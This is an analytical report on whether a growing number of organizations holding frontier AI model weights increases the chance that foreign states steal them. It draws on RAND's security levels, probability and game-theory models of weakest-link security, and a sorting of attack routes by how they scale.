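# Whether more holders of frontier AI model weights means more ways for states to steal them

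## What it means for several organizations to hold frontier model weights

A large language model is a program whose behavior depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights. A training process adjusts the weights over weeks or months, on thousands of specialized chips, until the model predicts text and carries out tasks well. Anyone with the file containing the final weights and enough computing power can run the model.

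Many of the companies that build frontier-class models (models that match or come close to the most capable of their time) keep the weights secret. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers, while the weights stay on guarded machines. The number of places with such machines has grown. Several developers have frontier-class models, cloud companies run copies for their customers, and some governments keep copies. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to want the weights, and people disagree about how the growing number of holders affects the danger. Some think each new holder gives spies another way in, while others think the theft of any one model matters less once many organizations hold comparable ones.

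### Why copying the file is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, explains that weights need strong protection because they are the product of a developer's spending on computing power, training data and engineering methods. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who copies the weights avoids these costs, which a rival would have to pay to rebuild them.

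According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. Running a model costs far less than training it. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees know, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

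A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, too much for the memory of a single chip, so a thief also needs software that spreads the model over many chips and engineers who can get it working without the developer's help. A state with its own AI industry would probably have both. Computing power is more likely to limit how widely the state can use the model, since a modest cluster could serve a team of hackers but a whole economy would need data centers.

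*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's weights from the know-how a developer needs to build the next model. A thief can use stolen weights at once, with no further research, but they reveal only some of that know-how. A thief who cannot improve on the stolen model will therefore fall behind again as the developer moves on. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thus goes a bit too far in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* when he calls a model "just a large file of numbers on a server" and argues that an adversary who steals it matches the developer's entire investment.

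A developer has no control over a stolen model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of models whose weights anyone can download: broader access, easier customization, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, the developer's inability to withdraw the model, and its inability to monitor how the model is used. A stolen model has all of these except broader access, which it also gains if the thief publishes the weights.

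### Who holds weights, and how the number grows

A holder is any organization whose machines store or run usable frontier-class weights. This report excludes models that developers have released for anyone to download because, as RAND points out, guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

The most familiar holder of a model's weights is its developer. Anthropic, for example, tightly limits access to its Mythos models because they are good at hacking. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a more limited version, Fable 5, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. This would not have affected a foreign intelligence service that had its own copy of the weights.

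Cloud companies hold model weights when they run other firms' models. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to outside developers' models through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, the company deploys each provider's models in a dedicated AWS account that the provider cannot access. A developer that sells through Bedrock therefore relies on Amazon's staff and systems to protect a copy of its model.

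Governments have begun to hold weights as well. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which does research for the US nuclear weapons program, announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. In a passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) reports that an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights, so the laboratory received the model file itself rather than just an account. OpenAI's o3 was near the frontier at that time but has since fallen well behind it, so a government that keeps an old model can also stop being a frontier holder.

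The number of holders can grow in two ways. A developer can give a copy of an existing model to a cloud company or a government, which creates another place to steal the same file from without adding a new model. Or a new developer can train a comparable model of its own, which adds both a place to steal from and a competitor.

The number of holders also differs from the number of copies. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, a developer's internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organization that runs the model independently. One developer may have copies in several of these settings, with different people and machines around each. A developer that rents its machines also shares custody of a single copy with the machines' owner, since the developer controls the software and the owner controls the building.

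### Theft, account misuse and distillation

Using a model without permission is different from stealing its weights. A person who signs up under a false name or logs in with a customer's password gets answers from the model but no copy of the weights. The model still runs on the holder's machines, where the holder can monitor traffic, refuse requests and close the account. RAND left this kind of misuse out of its analysis. But if an employee's password opens the storage where the weights are kept, using it is a step in stealing them.

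Distillation falls somewhere between the two. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The new model picks up some of the original's abilities without anyone copying the original's weights. RAND still includes distillation among the 38 routes of attack it catalogs, alongside model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the weights from the model's responses.

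Distillation should be considered separately from weight theft in deciding how many holders there should be, because it requires only the ability to use the model. The exposure comes from offering access to outsiders, and securing the stored weights better does little to reduce it. Distillation also affects the value of theft, since the more a rival can obtain through distillation, the less it gains by stealing the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name distillation from reasoning models among the methods that helped the Chinese company DeepSeek compete with leading US models on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power.

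### RAND's scales for attackers and defenses

RAND drew up two matching scales in 2024, using published sources and interviews with 32 experts. Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) ranks attacks by the people, time and money behind them. Security level (SL1 to SL5) ranks defenses by the strongest attack they can be expected to stop.

| Level | Attack (OC) | Approximate resources | Defense (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|
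| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateur attempts |
| 2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but significant access | Likely stops syndicates or insiders |
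| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, state support | Likely stops most standard operations by these institutions |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, state infrastructure built over decades | Could plausibly stop most top-priority operations |

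State attackers belong mainly to the bottom two rows, but the rows classify operations, so the same country can appear in both. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. If that is right, such a state could attempt an OC4 operation against every frontier holder within a single year, but it probably could not mount an OC5 operation against all of them.

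For each security level, RAND also lists the measures it would expect to find, such as two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with the technology then available. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Ratings of SL4 and SL5 are therefore less certain than ratings of SL1 and SL2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the definitions in July 2026, so the 2024 scale is still in use.

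### The two claims

The weakest-link claim starts from the fact that a copied file is as good as the original, so a thief has to succeed only once, against one holder. An intelligence service can study all the holders, try several and concentrate on the one with the poorest defenses. If the best-protected holder spends another hundred million dollars on security, the attacker will target another holder. The group is therefore only as secure as its least protected member, and a newcomer can lower the group's security or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

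Some of RAND's findings support this reasoning, although RAND was writing about the defenses of individual organizations. It warns that even if a system is otherwise well defended, thieves can still get the weights if less secure copies exist somewhere. It also notes that attackers who make many attempts are more likely to succeed at least once than they are on any single attempt. Both points extend easily to a copy of the same model held by another organization.

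*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organization Forethought, considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It makes a similar point, that fewer projects would have fewer security systems that could fail. But Forethought adds that the number of people and buildings to protect depends on the total size of the effort, however many projects share it, and that a single large project might attract earlier and more serious attacks. It concluded that the net effect on the chance of theft was unclear.

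The argument that several holders lower the stakes of a theft depends on what the thief could already do. A state that steals one of several comparable models gains little if that model is only slightly better than the best one it could already use, which might come from its own industry, a public download or an account opened by a front company. The victim also loses less because it had no monopoly, and defenders in many places have similar tools for finding and fixing the weaknesses the thief would exploit.

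More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders made a similar argument when they asked the Trump administration to lift its order on Anthropic's models. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that withdrawing them would deprive defenders while adversaries advanced. They were arguing about access limits, not theft, and many of them use such models in their work. A thief who gets a model's weights can remove its safeguards, even if four similar models exist elsewhere behind their developers' safeguards. The argument is therefore easier to make about a lost technological lead than about misuse.

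Both claims can be true, because one is about the chance of a theft and the other is about the harm a theft does. As an invented example, suppose that going from two holders to six raises the yearly chance of a theft from 10 to 25 percent. If the harm from a theft is 100 units with two holders and 30 with six, the expected yearly harm falls from 10 units to 7.5. If the harm from a theft is instead 50 units with six holders, the expected yearly harm rises to 12.5. Both claims are true in both cases, and whether expected harm rises or falls depends on the sizes of the two effects.

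The effect of adding holders also depends on whether they have copies of an existing model or develop their own. An extra copy can raise the chance of theft but does little to reduce the harm, since it adds no new competitor. An extra developer with a comparable model can raise the chance of theft and also reduce the harm. A spy will settle for the least protected holder only if that holder's model is nearly as good as the best, and in that case losing any one model matters less.

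Several kinds of evidence bear on these points. Mathematical models can show the assumptions under which the least protected holder determines the risk of theft, but not whether those assumptions are true of AI companies. Threat analyses can identify which routes of attack multiply as the number of holders grows, and security assessments and custody arrangements can show how unequal the holders' defenses are. The record of incidents shows what attackers have done, but it has a large gap. Many of RAND's interviewees said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Other closely guarded secrets have a longer history, but under different conditions. Comparisons between rival models can show how much a thief would gain over what it already has, which affects how much harm the theft would do.

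## Mathematical models of when the least protected holder decides the outcome

The weakest-link claim is that a group of holders is only as secure as its least protected member. Whether this is literally true depends on how thefts from different holders are related, as simple probability can show. How much each holder chooses to spend on security also matters, and economists have studied that choice for decades using models of city walls, airlines and computer networks.

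### The chance of at least one theft

Let pᵢ be the chance that state attackers steal the weights from holder i in a given year. The holder then keeps them safe with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the risks are independent, a theft from one holder makes a theft from another neither more nor less likely, and the chance that every holder stays safe is the product of these probabilities. The chance of at least one theft is the remainder:

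P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Nobody has measured these risks, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose three holders each face a 10 percent yearly risk of theft. All three stay safe with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, which leaves a 27.1 percent chance of at least one theft. If a fourth holder with a 40 percent risk joins, the chance that all stay safe falls to 0.729 × 0.6 = 0.437, and the chance of at least one theft rises to 56.3 percent.

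The group is now less secure than its least protected member, because attackers who fail against the weak holder may still succeed against a strong one. The weak holder nevertheless matters most. If one strong holder halves its risk to 5 percent, the chance of a theft falls only to 53.8 percent, but if the weak holder cuts its risk to 10 percent, the chance falls to 34.4 percent. This is partly because the weak holder has more room to improve. It is also because preventing a theft from one holder changes the outcome only if all the others stay safe, which is more likely when the others are the three strong holders. Cutting the weak holder's risk by one percentage point therefore lowers the chance of a theft by 0.73 points, compared with 0.49 points for a strong holder.

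A new holder raises the risk of theft most when the existing holders are secure. If ten holders each face a 1 percent risk, the chance of at least one theft is 9.6 percent, so each holder adds nearly its full risk. But if three holders each face a 90 percent risk, the chance is already 99.9 percent, and a fourth can add no more than a tenth of a point. If a state's top-priority (OC5) operations would succeed against almost any holder, the number of holders has little effect on their success. It matters more for standard (OC4) operations, which good defenses have a better chance of stopping.

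The risk of theft accumulates over years as it does across holders. If each year's risk is independent of the last, one holder with a 10 percent annual risk faces the same 34.4 percent risk over four years as four such holders face in a single year.

### When the same attackers beat everyone

At the opposite extreme from independence, the attacker's skill alone determines which holders lose their weights. Suppose each holder's defenses stop every attacker below a certain level of skill and none above it. Any attacker able to beat a strong holder can then also beat every weaker one. Stronger holders therefore lose their weights only in years when the weakest holder would too, and the chance of at least one theft is the largest pᵢ.

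| Yearly risk of each holder | Chance of a theft if risks are independent | Chance of a theft if risks are nested |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 27.1% | 10% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 40% | 56.3% | 40% |
| 5%, 10%, 10%, 40% | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 34.4% | 10% |

The claim that a group of holders is "only as secure as the weakest" is exactly right when their risks are nested, meaning that any attack that would succeed against a better-protected holder would also succeed against the weakest. A new holder then raises the chance of a theft only if it is less well protected than the current weakest. When the risks are independent, the claim is too optimistic, because every new holder raises the chance of a theft.

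RAND's scales resemble the nested case, because an operation that can defeat SL4 defenses should usually be able to defeat SL3 defenses. But some thefts depend on luck, since a well-protected company may have an engineer with gambling debts or a misconfigured server while a weaker company has neither. Real risks probably lie between the extremes, which are 40 and 56.3 percent in the four-holder example.

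A shared weakness also links the holders' risks. Suppose four holders each face a 10 percent annual risk of theft, including a 5 percent chance that attackers find a flaw in a product all four use. If the rest of each holder's risk is independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 23.5 percent, compared with 34.4 percent if the risks are fully independent. But the shared flaw exposes all four holders at once in one year out of 20, while fully independent risks would lead to theft from all four in one year out of 10,000. The average number of thefts per year is 0.4 in both cases. So for a given level of individual risk, shared weaknesses make it less likely that any holder suffers a theft, but much more likely that all of them do. A poor shared product can also raise every holder's individual risk.

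### An attacker who can try only one target

Both extremes assume that attackers can try every holder. If a state can carry out only one operation, the chance of a theft is its chance of success against the holder it picks. In the four-holder example, a state that knows which holder is weakest will succeed 40 percent of the time, the same as in the nested result, though for a different reason.

A state that cannot tell which holder is weakest has to pick one at random, so its chance of success is the average of the four risks, 17.5 percent. In that case, extra holders can lower the chance of theft. It would be 40 percent if the weak holder were the only one, and adding the three stronger holders cuts it by more than half. Relying on this would be unwise, because finding out which target is weakest is ordinary work for an intelligence service.

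An attacker's choice of target also depends on how valuable each model is. If a well-protected holder's model is worth five times as much as a poorly protected holder's, a 10 percent chance of stealing the first is worth more than a 40 percent chance of stealing the second. The well-protected holder is then the more likely target.

Assuming that a state can attack only one target is unrealistic for OC4 operations, because leading cyber powers can mount many of them. The assumption is more plausible for OC5 operations, which are much scarcer.

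### City walls and the cost of security

So far the holders' risks have been fixed, but holders can lower them by spending money. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), studied how much effort people put into a system on which several of them depend. He used three cases that the economist Jack Hirshleifer had compared in 1983:

- **Total effort:** everyone's efforts add up, as when many builders strengthen one city wall.
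- **Weakest link:** the lowest effort decides, as when attackers climb the wall at its lowest point.
- **Best shot:** the highest effort decides, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

In Varian's model, each participant benefits if the system works and pays for its own effort. He looked for Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where no participant can do better by changing only its own behavior. With total effort or best shot, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and the rest benefit without contributing. The participant doing the work still does too little, because it ignores the benefit to the others.

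In a weakest-link model, the lowest effort determines the outcome, so nobody gains by exceeding it and everyone matches it. Many levels of effort can be equilibria because no one wants to raise their effort first. The highest equilibrium is the level preferred by the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost.

In a simple version of the model, a newcomer can lower every firm's effort. Suppose a working system is worth 1 to each firm, and its chance of failure is e⁻ˣ, where x is the lowest effort that any firm makes. A firm that pays c per unit of effort will want to add effort until the chance of failure falls to c. Three firms with a cost of 0.1 can therefore settle at a 10 percent chance of failure. If a fourth joins with a cost of 0.4, it stops adding effort when the chance of failure reaches 40 percent, and the other three cut back to match because their extra effort no longer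 reduces that chance. The four firms would do best as a group if the chance of failure equaled their average cost, 17.5 percent, but the fourth firm would have to spend more than it wants to.

Varian shows that in the weakest-link case, a system becomes less reliable as participants with varying costs join, because a larger group is likely to include someone with a higher cost. If all participants are identical, their number makes no difference, and the best equilibrium is as good as any a planner could arrange. In this model, adding holders increases the danger only because it tends to make them more unequal.

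Laboratory evidence partly supports the theory. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the least free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games, as theory predicts. But in a pilot study for *Predicted and observed user behavior in the weakest-link security game* (2008), participants rarely settled on a fixed behavior, so an equilibrium may poorly predict what people do at any given moment.

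The weakest-link model only partly fits rival AI companies. If a state steals one frontier-class model, everyone who wanted to keep such models from that state has failed, however well the other companies protected theirs. But a developer usually loses more from the theft of its own weights than from the theft of a rival's, so it has a reason to protect itself better than the weakest company does and is unlikely to lower its security to match. The total-effort model fits badly because one company's security measures do not protect another's servers. The best-shot model fits a few tasks that help everyone once somebody has done them, such as finding a flaw in a common product and reporting it to the maker.

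Varian's remedies also differ by case. In his total-effort case, a workable remedy is to make the participant that can prevent failures most cheaply liable for the others' losses. This does not work in general in the weakest-link case, because everyone has to take care and a participant that expects full compensation has little reason to. For that case, Varian proposes a required standard of care, with liability only for those who fall short of it.

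### Why a holder spends too little

A company deciding how much to spend on security naturally counts its own losses from a theft of weights, but a theft can also harm its rivals, its government and people whom the thief attacks with the model. Unless someone makes the company pay for those harms, it will undervalue security and spend too little on it.

In an invented example, a company faces a 40 percent risk of theft if it spends nothing on security, and each $20 million it spends halves the risk. A theft would cost the company $290 million and society, including the company, $1.16 billion. The company does best for itself by spending $40 million, which cuts the risk to 10 percent. Another $40 million would cut the risk to 2.5 percent. The company doesn't spend it because its own expected losses would fall by only about $22 million, even though society's would fall by about $87 million.

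*Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) derives a similar result for firms whose efforts add up. Only the firm with the lowest cost invests, and it stops when another unit of effort would cost it more than it gains. With N firms, the best outcome for the group would require it to continue until the benefit of another unit to each firm had fallen to one Nth of the cost.

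A joint fund may not solve the problem, because a company can often benefit from its rivals' better security without joining. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2015) shows that no system of taxes and rewards can always produce the best level of security, attract every participant voluntarily and pay for itself. Weakest-link games are one of its counterexamples. Particular groups may still find a scheme that works, but AI companies cannot count on a voluntary scheme to attract the company whose security most needs to improve.

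Underinvestment is more serious when the opponent is a determined state. In a short model of one attacker and one defender, Varian makes success depend on the difference between their efforts. If the defender's cost, relative to what it has at stake, is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps trying. A company that counts only its own losses has less at stake than society does, so it may fail to deter an attack that it would have deterred if it had counted all the harm.

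### Airlines, computer viruses and burglar alarms

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies how one firm's carelessness can harm another that has paid for protection. In one example, airlines decide whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags removes the risk from those bags, but it has no time to check bags transferred from other airlines.

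In their example of two airlines, a bomb causes a loss of 1,000. An airline that does not screen has a 20 percent chance of a bomb from its own passengers, and an unscreened partner adds a 10 percent chance of a bomb in a transferred bag. Screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, an airline expects to lose 200 without screening, so it pays the 185. If the other does not, its total expected cost is 285 with screening and 280 without, so it does not screen. Both screening and neither screening are therefore stable outcomes, even though both airlines prefer the first.

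The effect of adding firms depends on how the harm spreads. A bomb can destroy only one plane, so adding airlines also spreads the danger over more possible victims, but a computer virus can infect every machine on a network. If each unprotected machine has a 10 percent chance of infecting a given neighbor, a machine with three unprotected neighbors has a 27.1 percent chance of being infected by at least one of them. The same formula gives the chance of at least one theft.

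With the other numbers unchanged, the owner of a protected machine would pay up to 180 for protection if it had one unprotected neighbor, about 146 if it had three and only 77 if it had nine. On a very large network of unprotected machines, the most the owner would pay approaches zero. Each of ten airlines would still pay up to about 181.

Weight theft is more like the virus, since one theft can eliminate every rival's lead over the thief. If a developer expects a state to get a comparable model from someone else anyway, it has less reason to protect its own. Extra holders can therefore increase the danger both by adding targets and by weakening existing holders' reasons to invest in security. But Kunreuther and Heal assume identical firms, perfect protection against direct attacks and a danger that strikes at a fixed rate. They also assume that several disasters are no worse than one, which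 is reasonable for weights only if the first stolen model gives the thief most of what it wants.

Having two stable outcomes is also a reason for hope. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that a limited group can sometimes tip everyone else into investing, and that the smallest group able to do so is also the cheapest. A few leading developers might therefore be enough to get the rest of the industry to invest, if the others' decisions depend on theirs.

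*Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) replaces Kunreuther and Heal's fixed chance of attack with an attacker who chooses a target by weighing the expected damage against the cost of attacking. The chance of an attack is therefore a result of the model instead of an input. This suits espionage better, although the attacker can strike only one target at a time.

When attackers can choose among targets, protecting one may only divert them to another. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a burglar who picks one of four identical houses, so each has a 25 percent chance of a break-in. If one owner installs a visible alarm, the burglar avoids that house and the risk to each of the others rises to 33 percent. A second alarm raises the risk to the remaining two to 50 percent. Each alarm makes the unprotected houses less safe, which gives their owners more reason to invest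 in protection.

### The weakest-target game

In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) model a "weakest-target game", in which the attacker always breaks into the least protected player and leaves the rest alone. In a weakest-link game, by contrast, everyone suffers when the least protected player fails.

When the attacker targets only the least protected player, that player can escape by spending slightly more than the next one, which then becomes the target and has the same reason to spend more. Players also do not want to spend more than they need to stay out of last place. If no defense can stop the attacker, no set of fixed choices is therefore stable, and players can reach an equilibrium only by choosing their protection at random within a range. Grossklags and colleagues found that in almost all settings, players spend more in total than would be best for the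 group.

The cheapest arrangement for the group is to leave one player unprotected as a decoy while the others spend almost nothing. This would make no sense for AI companies, because the thief would get a real model. A decoy server with worthless weights would be more sensible. The same study also considers a weaker attacker that good defenses can stop. In that case, all players may settle on full protection, provided it costs no more than insuring themselves against the loss.

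In the weakest-link version of their model, Grossklags and colleagues found that cooperation becomes fragile as the group grows. If each player has a small chance of giving up on protection, the chance that at least one does rises with the number of players. When each player's chance is 5 percent, the chance that at least one gives up is 18.5 percent with four players and 40 percent with ten. Once players expect someone to give up, they stop protecting themselves too and insure against the loss instead. Backups are the usual form of this insurance, but they don't stop a thief from using stolen model weights.

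Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015) reached a similar conclusion about overspending in *Multidefender Security Games*. In their simplest model, the attacker sees how well each defender protects its target and strikes the least protected one. If each target is worth at least as much as it costs to protect, then in the only equilibrium every defender protects its target fully. Five defenders, each with a target worth 10 that costs 4 to protect, would together spend 20 to prevent a single loss of 10.

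That spending looks wasteful only because the calculation excludes harm to outsiders. If the theft of a model also caused 30 in harm to the public, it would be worth spending 20 to prevent a total loss of 40. Competition to avoid being the easiest target could therefore offset some of the underinvestment that results when holders ignore other people's losses.

For AI companies, this is the best theoretical argument that more holders need not mean worse security, but it depends on strong conditions. Holders must be able to judge one another's defenses, the attacker must be unable to attack them all, and a holder must lose enough from a theft to want to prevent it. The second condition is less likely to hold against a state with many teams. A cloud company may not meet the third if it would lose little when a thief copied a customer's model.

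Lou and colleagues also used simulated networks and real power grids to study targets whose failures can spread to one another. When failures spread easily, dividing the system among a moderate number of defenders led to serious underinvestment, but dividing it among many sometimes brought the result back close to the best possible. When failures seldom spread, more division tended to increase overspending. The number of defenders therefore has no fixed effect on security in this model.

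### One budget and many weak points

A Colonel Blotto game is a contest in which two opponents divide limited resources among several battlefields. In *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, Paarporn and Marden (2026) present a version in which a defender must hold all |C| weak points and an attacker needs to break only one. Whoever commits more to a point wins it. In equilibrium, the defender draws an amount at random and puts that amount on every point, while the attacker puts everything on one point chosen at random. Paarporn and Marden prove that the defender has the same chance of success as it would in a single contest against an attacker with |C| times the budget. If the defender has a budget of 10 and the attacker has 2, the defender succeeds with probability 0.90 when there is one weak point, 0.70 when there are three, 0.50 when there are five and 0.25 when there are ten. To keep its success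 at 0.90 with ten points, it would need a budget of 100. The model assumes a single defender with one budget, and its spending must stay within that budget only on average. The model therefore fits one developer with copies in many places better than it fits rival companies. A new company brings its own security budget, and if every newcomer added 10 to a common pool, the formula would keep the defender's success at 0.90 however many there were. Real companies do not pool their budgets, so a rich developer's money cannot protect the weak points of a poorer developer.

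### What the models cannot show

None of these models can supply the real values of pᵢ. RAND's security levels rank defenses, but nobody knows the yearly chance that a state will steal the weights of a holder at SL3. Past thefts are a poor basis for estimating it because many state attacks stay secret. The risks can also change with the number of holders. An intelligence service that once put all its effort into one company may divide it among six, which would lower each company's risk, or it may increase its budget because the industry has grown.

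It is even harder to find out how far the risks move together. Consider two holders that each face a 5 percent risk of theft a year. If the risks are independent, both lose their weights in the same year about once in 400 years. If the risks are nested, so that a theft from one always comes in the same year as a theft from the other, this happens once in 20 years. The chance of a decade without a double theft is 98 percent in the independent case and 60 percent in the nested case, so even a complete ten-year record would be weak evidence about which is right. Evidence on how attackers get in is more useful, since some routes depend on one company's mistakes and others run through suppliers shared by many companies.

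## Threat analysis of which attack routes multiply with the number of holders

A new holder of frontier model weights has its own passwords, staff and buildings, but it probably buys the same chips and runs much of the same software as existing holders. How much it adds to the risk of theft therefore depends on how attackers get in. RAND's 2024 catalog of 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, is a useful starting point.

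### How RAND made its list

RAND interviewed eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, six government specialists in information security, six experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats. It also drew on academic papers, company security reports, government documents and news stories.

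RAND listed a suggested route if it found evidence that attackers had used the route successfully against a real system, if most of the experts who commented on the route judged it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public. The great majority of the 38 routes have been used somewhere, so the list is not speculative, though readers have to take the secret cases on trust.

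The experts then scored each route's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of RAND's five classes of attacker. RAND showed them draft scores, collected corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are rough summaries of opinion, not true averages. RAND ignored views that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a group that had already carried it out several times.

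Each score describes the chance that the most capable attacker in a class succeeds in one operation against an average technology company with only basic defenses. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if copying them would take several more steps.

Such judgments can establish that a route exists and roughly who can use it. For instance, eight of the routes are probably infeasible for amateurs, professional hackers and crime syndicates but feasible for states, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them. But the scores can't provide the yearly risks used in the probability formula, because a route that scores high against an average company may score much lower against a frontier developer with much better defenses.

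The experts also disagreed widely about what states can do and about attacks through employees, buildings and suppliers, where agreement would be most useful. Their views were similar on ordinary hacking and on the weaker classes of attacker, and they mostly agreed that there was large uncertainty about attacks specific to AI systems. RAND thinks its assessment is more likely to understate the threat than overstate it, partly because states have often developed new methods years before anyone else discovered them.

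### Sorting the routes by what makes them grow

RAND did not examine how the routes change as more organizations hold weights. The sorting in the table below is this report's own, and others could reasonably place some categories differently.

| RAND's category | Vectors | Grows mainly with | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Number of organizations | More staff means more people to trick |
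| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Number of organizations | One large organization can also have many stray copies |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery | 5 | Total size | Each organization screens its own job applicants |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Total size | Holders may share a data center |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps | 3 | Total size | Some methods work against common equipment |
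| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Shared weaknesses | Each organization installs its own updates |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Shared weaknesses | Each organization guards its own secret keys |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Shared weaknesses | Some vendors serve only one holder |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Mixed | None |

By this count, 15 routes grow mainly with total size, 11 depend mainly on shared weaknesses, and only seven grow mainly with the number of organizations. The AI-specific category is mixed because flaws in common machine-learning software expose many holders at once, while each model a company offers to the public gives outsiders another to imitate. The counts are a poor guide to danger because one badly configured server could be more useful to a thief than all seven kinds of physical access.

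Attack routes that grow with the number of organizations come closest to the independent risks assumed in the probability formula. Each holder sets up its own accounts, permissions and storage, and its security team makes its own mistakes. If a company with 600 employees split into two companies of 300, there would be two login systems to misconfigure instead of one. Each company would also have its own outside vendors with access to its information. A newcomer has to set up its systems and vendors quickly, probably while competing with established developers for experienced security staff.

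Some attack routes, such as recruiting insiders, depend more on how many people can copy the weights than on how many companies employ those people. Suppose a state has a 0.1 percent chance each year of recruiting any particular person who can copy the weights. If there are 300 such people, the state has a 26 percent chance each year of recruiting at least one, whether they all work for one company or are spread across six.

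But RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require unrestricted access to the whole file, so a company can give most of its staff interfaces that let them use the weights without copying them. If this cuts the number of people who can copy the weights from 300 to 50, the state's chance of recruiting one falls to 5 percent. Every holder still needs some administrators who can copy the weights. If six holders need 50 each, the total is 300 again and the chance returns to 26 percent. The danger from insiders can therefore rise with the number of holders even if the industry's total headcount stays the same.

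More holders also give a spy more companies to apply to. If a company's screening catches 80 percent of the applicants a foreign intelligence service sends, a spy has a 20 percent chance of getting a job there. A spy who applies to six such companies has a 74 percent chance of getting into at least one, if the companies screen independently and do not warn one another. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much of the human side of espionage.

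A small new holder in a country whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations could add more risk than a large one elsewhere. RAND mostly assumed that a foreign state was trying to steal the weights secretly, but it warned that organizations based in such countries will find protection much harder.

Attack routes through shared weaknesses grow the least with each new holder. If five developers already use a chip, cloud program or code library with a hidden flaw, a sixth developer that uses it does not make the flaw any easier to find. But RAND notes that states build up hacking capabilities and reuse them, so attacking the sixth as well takes far fewer resources than developing the method did.

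The least protected holder still matters when all holders share the same flaw. Using a secret flaw risks revealing it, and once the maker issues a fix, the attacker may lose access to every holder that installs it. A careful state will therefore use the flaw where it expects nobody to notice. Holders also differ in how quickly they install fixes, and those that take months rather than days remain exposed to attackers who may have learned of the flaw only from the fix.

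### One large project or several smaller ones

Forethought's paper on merging Western AI projects relies on the same distinction between number and size. Forethought, which calls the paper a rough research note, thinks that a merged project would have better security, all else equal. There would be fewer systems to defend, and the merged project would have more money to spend than any one of the separate projects. It would probably also work closely with the US government and have access to its strongest protections.

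Merging projects may change more than the number of weight holders. According to Forethought, a merged project might be larger and attract earlier or stronger attacks, while separate projects could improve their security. The government could provide strong security to several companies or require it of them, and companies might comply because they have so much money at stake. Research could also make strong security cheaper.

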